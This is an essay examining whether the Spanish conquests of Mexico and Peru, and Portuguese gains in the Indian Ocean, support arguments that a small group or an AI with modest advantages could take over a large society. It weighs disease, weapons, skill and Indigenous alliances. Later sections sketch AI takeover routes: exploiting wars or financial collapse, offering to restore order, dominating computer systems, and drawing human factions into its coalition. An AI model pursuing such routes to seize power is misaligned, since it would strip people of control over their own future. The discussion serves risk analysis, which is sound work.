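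In 2020, Matthew Barnett objected that Old World diseases were the main reason the American empires fell, and that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with it. He was summarizing Kokotajlo (2020) for a newsletter on AI alignment. Kokotajlo had given smallpox a single sentence in the story of Mexico, writing that it killed many on all sides and caused general chaos. Barnett relied on well-known books by Alfred Crosby, Jared Diamond and Charles Mann. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles, influenza or typhus, while most Spaniards had lived with such diseases since childhood. In Peru, on this account, smallpox arrived before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and two surviving sons then fought a civil war over the throne.

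Barnett also cited Africa. Europeans did not conquer most of it until the late nineteenth century, although he thought many African societies had no better technology than the Incas or the Aztecs. Africans had immunity to Old World diseases, and Europeans had little protection from malaria before quinine.

He accepted that a small group with slight advantages can take over a large area. But he denied that slight advantages are often enough by themselves, and he worried that the post would leave readers thinking they are.

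Kokotajlo first replied that disease gave Albuquerque no help in the Indian Ocean, so conquerors could succeed without it. Barnett said that Albuquerque had taken trading ports rather than civilizations. The history of Asia supports Barnett's answer, because Europeans there had weapons and cunning but no epidemic to help them, and for a long time they mostly held ports. Kokotajlo pointed out that Malacca was a state with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had, and that the British East India Company later won the battle of Plassey against a much larger army, though Plassey came two and a half centuries after Albuquerque.

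Kokotajlo answered the argument about Africa by arguing that if disease kept Europeans out, their weapons and cunning didn't fail there. He was right, but Africa is also not an example of Europeans succeeding without help from disease, so it does little to support his view.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had seized the emperor and allied with Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Mexica. Cortés had therefore made considerable progress without it, and Kokotajlo saw no important difference in how people treated Cortés before and after the epidemic.

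### What a 90 per cent loss does to an empire

Kokotajlo repeatedly replied with arithmetic. Suppose 500 Spaniards face an empire of 5 million people, so that they are outnumbered 10,000 to 1. If disease kills 90 per cent of the empire, 500,000 people remain and the Spaniards are still outnumbered 1,000 to 1. Winning against those numbers would still be astonishing, so on this reasoning disease does little to weaken the lesson of the conquests.

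Barnett thought an empire that had lost 90 per cent of its people would more or less have stopped being a civilization, with its chain of command in ruins. He could even imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if 90 per cent of the Spanish had died. Another participant summarized this view as a loss of 99.9 per cent or more of the empire's power, and Kokotajlo accepted the summary. The empire's 5 million people then count for no more than 5,000, which leaves the conquistadors outnumbered by at most 10 to 1. Kokotajlo had expected them to win on paper at those odds, so on this view their victory needs no further explanation.

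For the sake of this argument both men used the same death toll. They disagreed about the rule that turns deaths into lost power. Let usable power be

N × s × c,

where N is the population before the epidemic, s is the share that survives, and c is the share of survivors whom the rulers can still feed, organize and command. On Kokotajlo's rule c stays close to 1. On Barnett's, with s at 0.1, c must fall to about 0.01.

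The ratios also leave out Cortés's Indigenous allies, who caught smallpox too. If 100,000 allied warriors face 100,000 defenders and disease kills 40 per cent of each, then 60,000 face 60,000. A thousand immune Spaniards fighting alongside the allies go from about 1 per cent of their side to 1.6 per cent. The epidemic makes the Spaniards more important within their army, but it gives neither army much advantage unless it harms one more than the other.

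A participant in the discussion after Kokotajlo's June talk doubted that anyone should be multiplying populations. If each conquest helps with the next, once a conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, how much it gains depends mainly on how much there is to conquer. Kokotajlo agreed, and called his own comparison of odds on paper with odds in reality "a non-starter". A conquering force's growth depends heavily on how many of the defeated join it. Twelve victories, each over an equal opponent, multiply its strength more than a thousandfold if it recruits 80 per cent of each opponent, but only about ninefold if it recruits 20 per cent. An epidemic could therefore decide a war by making people more willing to side with the invader, even if it killed few of them. Kokotajlo also came to see this as the crux. He predicted that historians would attribute the alliances to hatred of Tenochtitlan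 and hopes of using the Spaniards against it, and said he would concede if they attributed them to the despair and confusion caused by disease.

### How many died, and when

The figure of 90 per cent describes roughly a century of population decline, not the war itself. *Columbus and COVID-19* (Lovell, 2020) reproduces the best-known estimates for central Mexico, by Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah. They put the population at 25.2 million in 1518, 16.8 million in 1532, 6.3 million in 1548, 2.7 million in 1568 and 1.1 million in 1605. By these estimates, the population had fallen by a third a decade after the conquest, and by nearly 90 per cent only after fifty years. The starting figure is also disputed, and some scholars prefer one as low as 4.5 million.

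The historical demographer Robert McCaa (1995) examined Spanish accounts of the 1520 smallpox epidemic and those in Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica, in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe in the Conquest of Mexico*. He was answering Francis Brooks, who had called the outbreak a mild attack with little further effect. McCaa was initially somewhat sympathetic to Brooks's case but came to reject most of it. He concluded that the share who died was between a tenth and a half, perhaps near the midpoint. A Spaniard who fought at the siege of Tenochtitlan put it at more than a quarter. PBS's *How smallpox devastated the Aztecs* gives 40 per cent for the capital in a single year, within McCaa's range.

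With 30 per cent dead, the ratio in the worked example barely changes, from 1:10,000 to 1:7,000. Barnett's rule also becomes harder to defend. For usable power to fall by 99.9 per cent while 70 per cent of the people are still alive, the rulers must lose control of all but one in 700 survivors. The Mexica clearly kept more control than that, since they held their capital against a siege for nearly three months in 1521.

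McCaa's dates support Kokotajlo on timing. Smallpox arrived in April or May 1520 with the fleet that Narváez brought to arrest Cortés. It spread slowly inland and reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. By then Cortés had ruled through Moctezuma, and the Mexica had thrown the Spaniards out. But the same dates also lend some support to Barnett, because the Spaniards lost badly at the capital before the epidemic and won when they returned after it. In the meantime they had also rested, received reinforcements and begun building ships, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of smallpox.

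The deaths of rulers probably mattered more than the total number of deaths. Cuitlahuac, who succeeded Moctezuma and led the Mexica when they drove the Spaniards out, died of smallpox after eighty days in power, about a month before Cortés renewed his campaign. New Mexica rulers normally secured obedience by raiding subject towns. Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no chance to do this, and Cortés won the towns over one at a time, often by diplomacy. Smallpox also killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan leader who had argued for standing by the Spaniards after their defeat, but by then he had secured his people's loyalty to them. Cortés wrote to the Spanish king, Charles V, that many chieftains were dying and that people wanted him to appoint replacements.

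This is a version of Barnett's broken chain of command, in which an invader repaired the chain in his own interest. But Cortés was writing to justify appointments he had no authority to make, so his account is not neutral. His letters are also a poor guide to the importance of disease in general. By McCaa's count, smallpox takes up about half a page of some 250. EBSCO's *Aztec Empire smallpox epidemic*, an encyclopedia entry, contrasts this with the emphasis Indigenous chronicles place on the epidemic, and notes that historians still disagree about its role in the conquest. Lovell, a geographer, calls smallpox the primary reason Tenochtitlan fell. The evidence McCaa collected better supports a weaker claim, that smallpox made the second campaign much easier but nobody can say whether Cortés would have won without the epidemic.

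In Peru the argument depends heavily on how the emperor Huayna Capac died. Lovell follows the usual account, in which an epidemic had entered the northern Andes by 1524, killed Huayna Capac and his heir, and so set off the civil war. He thinks disease did as much as Pizarro's strength to give the Spaniards the Inca capital. But McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013), in *Why Blame Smallpox?*, question whether smallpox killed the emperor and whether it explains the collapse of Peru's population. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre, reports in *Telltale DNA* that DNA evidence has since confirmed that the Spaniards brought smallpox to the Incas. The first major outbreak remains hard to date, partly because few of the knotted cords on which the Incas kept records survive. Forced labour, hunger and violence probably caused some of the deaths and made epidemics more likely.

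For the comparison with AI, the disease that killed Huayna Capac matters less than the war that followed, because emperors die of other causes too and empires have split over a succession without any epidemic. Kokotajlo made this point when he argued that the disorder Pizarro exploited was of a common kind. Barnett replied that "in times of chaos, groups can conquer other groups" is close to a truism. It is not a truism in Pizarro's case, because he brought 168 men rather than 50,000, and disorder alone does not explain how so few won.

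Kokotajlo also suggested checking whether small bands of outsiders took over European states after the Black Death, though neither of them did this. He predicted that they mostly had not. If he was right, mass death alone is not enough to let a small group of outsiders take over a society. But the plague also struck Europe's neighbours, and no invader was largely immune to it.

### Kokotajlo's test of himself

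The predictions that Kokotajlo scored against Prescott's history bear on this dispute too. These are some of those on disease, information and weapons.

| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed within a factor of ten as many of Cortés's allies as of his enemies | 80% | Yes |
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes |
| The book would contain evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Probably not |
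| In Peru, a smaller population and a civil war without disease would have served Pizarro just as well | 70% | Yes |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics noticeably less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
| In Mexico the order of importance was steel armour, horses, steel weapons, guns | 20% | No, horses came first |

Kokotajlo's stated confidence in his four predictions about disease implied 2.9 successes, and he counted three. That is good calibration, though four cases are little evidence. But at least two of the predictions could be true even if disease had helped Cortés enormously. The "within a factor of ten" prediction would be true if smallpox had killed nine enemies for every ally. The prediction about winning without disease would be true if smallpox had raised Cortés's chances from 15 per cent to 60, and in that case Barnett would be largely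 right. Kokotajlo himself thought the chance without disease was definitely above 10 per cent and possibly above 50. He reasoned that the revolt in Tenochtitlan might never have happened if the Spaniards had not massacred nobles at a festival while Cortés was away.

Kokotajlo was the only judge, and he admitted that the criteria were vague. He also thought he might have forgotten the prediction about later control by the time he reached the relevant chapters. Prescott's book gives no figures for deaths from disease, so he scored the comparison of allies with enemies using its statements that smallpox raged everywhere and the names of a few prominent Tlaxcalans who died. Dominik Lukes, who objected even to calling these events conquests, warned him that such an old history was a poor guide and recommended newer ones. Kokotajlo suspected that the newer books were more tendentious. However,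 the histories that led him to withdraw his caveat about chaos included Mann's *1493*, which Barnett had cited against him.

Kokotajlo's most useful results concern weapons. He had expected guns to matter little, and he found this was true of handheld guns, though cannons were good for knocking down fortifications. Horses mattered more than he had expected, partly because the Aztecs never quite learned to stop cavalry with pikes. He had left ships off his list, but a shipbuilder with the expedition organized a small fleet on the lake around Tenochtitlan, and Kokotajlo later concluded that the Spaniards might not have won without it.

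### A much larger gap in weapons

If the conquistadors' lead in weapons was huge, their success isn't evidence about what modest leads can do, and Kokotajlo's argument fails for a reason unrelated to disease. The military historian Bret Devereaux offers support for this objection in ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), a series on his blog about the strategy game *Europa Universalis IV*. He puts Native American armies "thousands of years behind" those of Old World farming societies in military technology, though he says the gap often didn't extend to other fields. The decisive advantages were mostly old ones, such as horses, pikes, metal axes and dense, disciplined formations. He thinks a Roman legion or a Han Chinese army, some fifteen centuries earlier, would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean.

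Devereaux calls the outcome "wildly overdetermined", meaning that germs, steel, horses, ships or disciplined formations alone would have given an Old World society an advantage that was likely to prove overwhelming. This is as much a problem for Barnett as for Kokotajlo. A natural test of a cause is whether the result would have been different without it. When several causes are each sufficient, removing any one of them would not change the result, so it makes little sense to single out disease as the cause.

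Kokotajlo replied that he saw no strong conflict, since he also thought technology was the main factor and had only added cunning to it. This concedes too little, because his conclusion about AI depends on the technological lead having been modest rather than thousands of years long.

The fighting in Mexico gives him a better defence. In June 1520 the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, even though the Spaniards had horses, steel, cannons and disciplined infantry, so none of those advantages was sufficient for a force of that size. Devereaux's claim is about societies that can send an army across an ocean and, presumably, another if the first fails, and it is plausible at that scale. Cortés had a small army at most, and he had to find the rest of his numbers locally.

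The Indian Ocean needs a different explanation, because the large states of Asia were roughly equal to Europe in land warfare until the later eighteenth century. The Portuguese advantage was at sea. Devereaux writes that differences in shipbuilding made their warships "functionally unbeatable by anything else afloat in the region". These ships let them enforce the *cartaz*, a pass they required merchant vessels to carry, and so control trade without governing the trading countries. They were much weaker on land, and the early European forts often survived only because local rulers tolerated them. Kokotajlo points out that Albuquerque's opponents sometimes had more cannons, but that matters little if the ships carrying them could not win.

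Albuquerque's conquests show what conquerors could do without the help of disease, but he relied on a large lead in the one area that mattered for his aims. Mexico and Peru had both an epidemic and a wide gap in weapons, while most of Asia had neither. Barnett's explanation and Devereaux's therefore account equally well for why Europeans took empires in America but ports in Asia.

### The evidence for skill

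Skill is the hardest of the three to measure, and much of the testimony for it comes from the conquerors and their friends. In one famous story, the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods, which would suggest that Cortés succeeded because his men were quick-witted and the Mexica were credulous. The historian Camilla Townsend traces the story's origins in *Burying the White Gods* (2003). Francisco López de Gómara, a former chaplain to Cortés who had never been to the Americas, was one of the first to put it in print, in an account published in 1552. Kokotajlo rejects the story in his post, but he still began reading Prescott expecting to find the Aztecs preoccupied with prophecy.

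Better evidence of skill comes from the months after the defeat of June 1520. The Spaniards had good weapons when they lost, so weapons alone cannot explain their recovery. Cortés had ships built for a siege on a lake, and when local rulers died, he used the opportunity to install friendly successors. Neither smallpox nor weapons would have achieved this without him. But he might still have failed without the epidemic, and one good general does not show that the conquistadors as a group were more cunning than their opponents.

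### What each explanation would mean for AI

If disease was the main cause, the conquests are a warning about pandemics. Barnett drew this conclusion himself, and thought the possibility of an AI using disease against people deserved study as a separate category of risk, whether or not any conqueror was clever. An AI would be immune to every human disease, whereas the Spaniards were immune to only some. But the Spaniards did not plan the epidemic, and mass death in their colonies did them serious harm. On the Caribbean islands, they ran so short of labour that they raided neighbouring islands for slaves. An AI that still needed people to run power stations and chip factories would have a similar reason to keep them alive, until machines could do the work.

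The death toll from smallpox also depended heavily on the victims' circumstances. In 1520 nearly everyone fell ill at once, so nobody was left to bring food and water, and many starved. McCaa cites an outbreak among the Hopi in 1898 and 1899. Of 421 infected people who accepted nursing, 24 died, or about 6 per cent. In a smaller settlement that declined it, the death rate was 74 per cent. There was no cure for smallpox. Keeping care and food supplies going would likewise reduce the harm from a pandemic, whatever its source.

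If the conquests succeeded because of disorder, and disease was only what happened to cause the disorder, then the danger from AI depends on how stable the world is. An AI that could wait would need only one serious war or financial collapse that it was in a position to exploit. It might then offer to help restore order, as Cortés did in towns whose rulers had died.

If a large gap in weapons explains the conquests, that would support the argument that a superintelligence could win with inventions nobody has thought of, but it would remove most of the support for the claim that a slight lead is enough. This explanation is also hard to apply to AI, because the Spaniards inherited horses, steel and drill from thousands of years of Old World warfare that the Mexica had no part in. An AI has no such separate past and would have to build its lead quickly, on equipment that people initially control.

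Portuguese sea power suggests that an AI could be dangerous with an advantage in only one area. Albuquerque needed to be ahead only at sea, because the trade he wanted had to cross water. Banks, power grids and armies now depend on software much as the spice trade depended on ships. An AI that was far ahead in attacking and defending computer systems, but unremarkable elsewhere, might gain control of a great deal without being able to govern any of it. It is less clear whether that could grow into a takeover, since the Portuguese never turned their command of the sea into rule over the large states of Asia.

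Of the three explanations, only skill supports the inference Kokotajlo most wants to draw, that intelligence could help an AI take over as cunning helped the conquistadors. There is some evidence for this explanation, but it is limited and concerns an unusual kind of skill. Cortés was good at finding people who already wanted Tenochtitlan to fall. An AI with the same talent would need to find people with equally strong reasons to join it.

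## What the conquered peoples did

Many historians now think "How did a few hundred Spaniards defeat an empire of millions?" is a bad question. Explanations based on disease, weapons and skill all try to answer it. Jason Dyck, who reviews eight recent books in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, calls the question misleading. The books instead examine how Spaniards, Africans and many Indigenous groups came to fight on the same side, each for their own reasons.

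The objection applies to most uses of the European-contact analogy. The usual account describes a few Europeans acting and millions of other people only suffering the results. ICT, an Indigenous news outlet, objected that such history makes Native people "seem invisible or powerless". Such history is also a poor basis for conclusions about AI. If other people did most of the fighting, for their own purposes, the Spaniards' advantages explain less of the outcome than the argument from Mexico assumes.

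### Who fought at Tenochtitlan

The best-known statement of the objection is the chapter "Invisible Warriors" in the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven myths of the Spanish conquest* (2003). Restall rejects the ideas that a handful of exceptional men won the wars, that they were the king's soldiers, and that they were all white. Publishers Weekly's review of the book sums up the conquest he describes as "in many respects a civil war between natives". Restall has since decided that even the phrase "native allies" puts the Spaniards too near the centre, because it was often local leaders who made the alliances.

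In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004), the art historian Samuel Edgerton accused Restall of attacking straw men and of underrating the mounted lancer, whom he compared to a tank. Edgerton may be right about the lancers, but there were very few of them.

Kokotajlo's figures for the final assault in 1521 support Restall. He estimates that there were 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, so the Spaniards made up at most 1.2 per cent of their own side. With his highest figure for the allies, they made up 0.5 per cent. His figure for the Spaniards is about right, since Cortés counted roughly 900 men on parade that April. His ranges for the allies and the defenders are so wide that the defenders may have outnumbered the attackers by nearly four to one or been outnumbered by five to two. Either way, the war was between two coalitions made up almost entirely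 of people from Mexico.

According to *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), most of the attackers were Nahuas, who spoke the same language as the Mexica, and most had been subjects of the empire. At the end of June, the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and executed them on top of the main temple, and tens of thousands of the attackers went home. They returned in July, once the defenders had retreated into a single district. If 30,000 left, each of the 900 Spaniards would have had to be as effective as about 33 warriors to make up for the loss.

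Tlaxcala was the Spaniards' most important ally. It had never belonged to the Aztec empire, though Kokotajlo describes it as a city that was thinking about rebelling against the Aztecs. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Tlaxcalans had held the empire off for decades. They also fought the Spaniards in September 1519, then joined them and provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food, and a safe place to retreat to.

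The Tlaxcalans later played down those first battles. They had good reason to, because they were using a record of loyalty to bargain for self-government. An illustrated history they prepared for the Spanish king shows local people greeting Cortés with turkeys. But a huge map painted by the Otomi, who lived on Tlaxcala's northern frontier and fought beside the Tlaxcalans, shows bearded horsemen cutting off heads.

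Carballo also explains why the allies, who were right that Tenochtitlan could fall, misjudged what sort of rule would replace it. Even Tenochtitlan mostly taxed the cities it dominated and left their politics and religion alone, so the allies did not expect the direct control that Spain was starting to impose.

### What the Mexica thought they were facing

Restall and Camilla Townsend both reject the legend that the Mexica took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, returning from the east as prophecy had foretold. If the legend were true, the Mexica would hardly have made decisions at all. In *Burying the White Gods*, Townsend draws on both Nahuatl and Spanish sources and finds no meaningful evidence that anyone told a story of the god's return before the conquest. The complete version first appears in the Florentine Codex, a work on Nahua life that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with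 Indigenous assistants and edited in the 1560s. In the codex, people also take an earlier explorer for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, which undermines the story. Cholula, the one city in the empire where Quetzalcoatl was prominent, was also the only one to mount a concerted attack on Cortés during his march to the capital.

The Nahuas called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". Townsend argues that the word could also mean a powerful being or a person who impersonated a deity in a ceremony. Nahuas identified people by their city and role, and the Spaniards had no known city and no role, so the Nahuas needed another word for them. The conquistador Bernal Díaz tells a story that fits her reading. As a joke, Cortés sent some villagers a lame, one-eyed old musketeer to fight the Mexica for them, and the local chiefs spread the news that they had a *teotl* on their side. They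 seem to have wanted a frightening sorcerer to use against the tax collectors.

Townsend also suggests that Indigenous writers came to repeat the legend because a prophecy gave their families an excuse. Sahagún's assistants were sons and grandsons of the Tenochtitlan elite, the class that people might have blamed for failing to see the invasion coming.

Moctezuma, the Mexica emperor, behaved sensibly on the evidence, so credulity does not explain the Mexica defeat, and a more sceptical society would not necessarily be safe. He had the coast watched after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats, and received constant reports. He offered the Spaniards yearly tribute to turn back, and apparently tried at least twice to have them killed on the way. Townsend thinks he then let them into the city to avoid a battle outside it. His neighbours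 put up with Mexica arrogance in return for peace, and heavy losses within sight of the capital would have ruined him politically even if he had won.

She also doubts the famous claim, which Kokotajlo accepts, that Cortés seized Moctezuma soon after arriving and ruled through him for months. Following the historian Francis Brooks, she argues that the arrest came only in April 1520, when Narváez landed to arrest Cortés. For five months Cortés had told nobody abroad of his supposed triumph, although he had men who could build ships. In his own account, Moctezuma is a prisoner at one moment and in control the next. Cortés also had a legal motive to exaggerate, because the Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted willingly or that he won in a just war. Cortés therefore needed to show that Moctezuma had submitted before the Mexica rose up.

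If Townsend is right, Mexico is a poor example of a small group controlling a large society from the top, although Pizarro's use of Atahualpa in Peru is still an example of this. Her dating of events also weakens Kokotajlo's reply to Barnett about disease, because that reply relied on Cortés having ruled Mexico before smallpox arrived.

### Why the Spaniards came out on top

The coalition explains how Tenochtitlan fell, but not why Spain, rather than Tlaxcala or another local power, ended up ruling Mexico. Townsend attributes this to technology, in which she includes ships and printing. She accepts that without their allies the Spaniards would have starved or been killed by more numerous enemies. But she thinks the allies stayed because of the harm the Spaniards could do to them. Cortés wrote that he burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before the Tlaxcalans asked for peace.

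Ships mattered even more. Seven arrived with men and supplies in the middle of 1520, and three more early in 1521. Historians usually say that the allies who left during the siege returned because the victory Nahua priests had predicted within eight days did not come. Townsend points out that, in Cortés's letter, the surrounding lands rejoin him just after news arrives of another ship, with powder and crossbows as proof. Cortés wanted reinforcements from Spain, so he had reason to stress how much they helped, but the order of events suggests that the ship may have helped bring the allies back.

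Townsend concludes that if Cortés had failed, a later expedition would have succeeded, and calls this inevitable. One war can't justify so strong a word, though she also cites many other conquests. Her argument still weakens the idea that a small force won on its own. Kokotajlo wrote that the three conquests he discussed were more or less finished without support from home. Spain never sent a national army to Mexico, but ships kept bringing soldiers, horses and gunpowder, and everyone could see that more might come. Cortés's company fought as a small part of a large Indigenous army and was backed by a large society across the Atlantic.

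A new AI system would have no society behind it in this sense. It might be able to copy itself for reinforcements, but only where it could get computers to run the copies. Potential allies' belief that more copies were coming might matter as much as the number already running.

### "They didn't"

Dominik Lukes, who has written about the misuse of historical analogies, took the objection further in his exchange with Kokotajlo. He said that the answer to how Europeans conquered these places should be "They didn't". In his view, Cortés and Pizarro used local allies to destroy two new and very unpopular empires, and the Spaniards then had far less control than Germany had over occupied Poland. Most people in the region did not come under effective government until much later. People call it a conquest because they know what the world looked like in 1890. In 1800, China was still a major power,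 Indigenous Americans were winning about as many encounters as they lost, and Europeans in Africa mostly depended on the goodwill of local rulers.

Lukes recommended *Empires of the Weak*, a book by the political scientist J. C. Sharman that argues this even more forcefully. Sharman attacks the theory that constant warfare gave European states better armies, which then conquered the world. In his article *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that these armies never went overseas. Before the Industrial Revolution, he says, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to strong non-Western states. In a review of the book, also titled *Empires of the Weak*, Kinkel (2019) adds that when European states did send large professional armies against a non-European power, the Ottomans, they lost more often than they won.

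This is a serious problem for the view that European expansion was one long run of victories by small forces. It matters less for Mexico, where Sharman agrees that Cortés overthrew the empire and credits allies and disease.

Sharman also says that "Europeans didn't win in the end", since their empires later fell (quoted in Asian Review of Books' *Empires of the Weak*). I. William Zartman replies in his *Book review* that this is a bit like calling the Roman Empire a failure because it eventually declined. The end of an empire did not always return power to the people who had lost it. As Asian Review of Books puts it, "India is Indian in a way that Peru is not Incan". Independence in the Americas was generally about political rights for local whites.

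Kokotajlo agreed with most of what Lukes said about the facts but still held that the Spanish conquered the Aztecs. If they did not, he replied, then Alexander did not conquer Persia. He argued that what matters for AI is how long people have a realistic chance to throw the invader out. He considers a people conquered once that chance is gone, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. He worries that with AI the chance might last only a year.

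This definition is better for discussing takeover, because takeover also depends on what people can no longer reverse. But it makes the conquest much harder to date. When Tenochtitlan surrendered in August 1521, according to the Oxford University Press article on the siege, the thousand Spaniards present were very far from controlling Mexico, and Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco were poised to dominate the region. Spaniards fought in and around the old empire for another 26 years, and most of the people fighting on their side were still Mesoamericans. T may therefore have come well after the fall of the capital. If so, Kokotajlo was wrong to think that events moved too quickly for people to learn about the invaders and unite against them.

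He acknowledged that he could be wrong, since the Spaniards may have remained because too few people wanted to expel them. There is some evidence for this. Stephanie Wood, in a chapter of Huber and Schwaller's *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* (2025), found little sign in colonial Nahuatl references to the war that Nahuas thought of themselves as a conquered people. Huejotzingo, another city that had fought beside the Spaniards, wrote to the king in 1560 that "we never abandoned or left them", in a letter that Restall quotes and Far Outliers' *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012) reproduces. People who see themselves as partners in a victory have no reason to organize a revolt. A society could pass T this way without noticing, which is worse for Kokotajlo's purposes than a quick defeat because more time would not help.

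### Letting others do the fighting

Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, used the same facts to make the analogy more worrying. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), he said that locals made up the overwhelming majority of the forces that overthrew the Aztecs, and that the Spaniards gradually subjugated those allies too. He thought this made it more plausible that human factions, "trying to navigate things for themselves", would do much of the work of subjugating humanity for an AI. Patel added the example of the East India Company, which allied with one Indian kingdom against another. The Company also relied on loans from wealthy Indian bankers, and after it took over the revenues of Bengal, it became richer than any Indian state.

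An invented example shows how every faction can act sensibly and all of them can still lose. Suppose a city has to decide whether to join some newcomers, and values the possible results like this:

| | Newcomers win | Newcomers fail |
|---|---|---|
| City joined them | 3 (favoured subject) | 2 (neighbours take revenge) |
| City refused | 1 (punished subject) | 4 (still independent) |

If a city thinks the newcomers will win with probability p, joining them is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, and refusing is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. Joining is therefore better when p is above 0.5. Every city would prefer independence, worth 4, to favoured treatment, worth 3, but if they all expect the newcomers to win, they will all join and the newcomers will win as a result.

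Now suppose one city has a powerful enemy next door, so that its independence is worth only 2.5. It will join once p is above 0.2. A city in Tlaxcala's position therefore joins early. Its soldiers make a victory more likely, and cities with fewer grievances follow. The example also fits the siege, in which allies left after a Spanish defeat and came back when the defenders were losing.

Knowing how things turned out for the Tlaxcalans would not necessarily stop a city from joining the newcomers. Even a city that knows it will end up with 3 rather than 4 still does best to join if it expects the newcomers to win. Convincing the city that the newcomers will lose, or giving it less reason to hate its neighbours, would help more.

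The objection about what conquered peoples did most weakens the version of the argument in which the stronger side simply has better weapons, because a few hundred men did not take Tenochtitlan with their weapons alone. It lends some support to Kokotajlo's version, which already gave diplomacy much of the credit. A small group did end up in charge of a large society, but only because that society was already divided, and the Mexican case doesn't show how often an AI would find human factions that feared each other more than they feared it.

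The comparison with the Tlaxcalans may not favour the AI. They had decades of experience with the Mexica and none with the Spaniards, and they took a chance on the Spaniards. A government today might know that a particular AI system was dangerous to everyone. But it might also believe that it was only buying a product, or that a rival would accept the same offer if it refused.

### Choosing from the weaker side

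Claire Zabel, who has worked on grants to reduce risks from AI, asked what the weaker side in these conquests should have done, whereas most writers who use them ask how the stronger side won. In *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, she compares the Mexica with the Māori of New Zealand and the Aboriginal peoples of Australia. She acknowledges that she did little research beyond reading *Aztec*, a novel by Gary Jennings, reading a little about the other two cases and questioning AI systems about them, and she invites historians to correct her.

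She lists several options Moctezuma had. He could have killed Cortés to gain time, at the risk of a worse expedition later. He could have held out for longer, allied with the Spaniards at once, or shown what his warriors could do and then asked for terms. Each option has an obvious drawback, and even with five hundred years of hindsight she could not tell which was best. She suggests that the Tlaxcalans may have preserved more lives by allying quickly. But they fought Cortés in several battles before they made peace, which is closer to the last option on her list.

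Her claims about what they gained are better supported. She says they received exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms, and kept their own names. Carballo's account, published by Oxford University Press, confirms the general picture, describing Tlaxcala as a partly self-governing "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century. Tlaxcalans were still seeking privileges in 1584, more than sixty years after the war, when a delegation visited Philip II and one of its nobles obtained a coat of arms and privileges for his city.

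A reader told Zabel that allying quickly looked like a fairly robust strategy, since the Spaniards had a legalistic culture and had not come to exterminate anyone. She replied that the Spaniards wanted gold and forced labour, and that the Mexica could not easily have known how legalistic they were, particularly as Cortés was acting without permission. She also raised a better objection, that the gains from allying may have been zero-sum. Spain rewarded Tlaxcala for helping to defeat someone else. If every city had allied with Cortés on the first day, none would have had much to offer him, and he would have had little reason to exempt any of them from tribute.

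For New Zealand and Australia, Zabel argues that British settlement was catastrophic in both, but noticeably worse in Australia. She thinks that the Treaty of Waitangi had some meaningful effect, even though its English text gave up far more sovereignty than the Māori one. In Australia the British treated the land as *terra nullius*, nobody's land, and recognized even fewer Indigenous rights. (The Latin phrase became the usual label for this policy only much later.)

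She offers several explanations for the difference:

- The Māori had bought firearms through trade, built sophisticated fortifications and could field larger forces.
- They farmed, lived more densely, and had chiefs with whom the British could negotiate, while most Aboriginal people lived in small mobile bands.
- This made the Māori more useful as trading partners.
- Britain settled New Zealand about fifty years later, after it had ended slavery and when the treatment of Aboriginal people had become an embarrassment.

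Her point about Māori fighting ability is sound. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 Māori beat back an assault by a British force of some 1,700. But the Crown still confiscated large areas of Māori land because of the wars, so showing that they could inflict heavy losses did not reliably win Māori good terms. The comparison also can't show which of her explanations matters, because the two cases differ in all of these ways at once. A change of opinion in London could explain much of the gap even if Māori had had no muskets.

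Zabel draws lessons from these cases for anyone about to meet a stronger power. The weaker side should keep the technological gap small and adopt the other side's technology fast. It should be well coordinated and make clear how much it could harm an attacker or benefit a trading partner, preferably without violence that invites reprisals. It should also learn as much as it can about its opponent.

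Closing a military gap during a war is hard, as the Mexica found. According to Townsend's *Burying the White Gods*, they made extra-long spears against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not track them, and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. But when they captured a cannon, they lacked the powder and training to use it, so they sank it in the lake. In Peru, Inca forces captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder, but they still lost. The Māori, by contrast, had decades to arm themselves through trade. Sharman argues that non-Western states that copied European methods often became easier to defeat, and that irregular tactics gave invaders more trouble.

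This advice is harder to follow when the stronger power is an AI. A musket's new owner could use it for any purpose, including shooting at the people who had sold it. But if people adopted more AI to keep up with a misaligned one, they would need to be sure that the new systems were themselves aligned.

Lukes points to a case that complicates the lesson about coordination. The Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, whom he describes as more fragmented and therefore more resilient. An invader can seize an empire's single capital and ruler, but the Maya were hard to capture all at once. The Mexica suffered because their neighbours would join an invader. A society can be decentralized without its parts being enemies, so Zabel's advice still holds if it means avoiding betrayal rather than putting everyone under one command.

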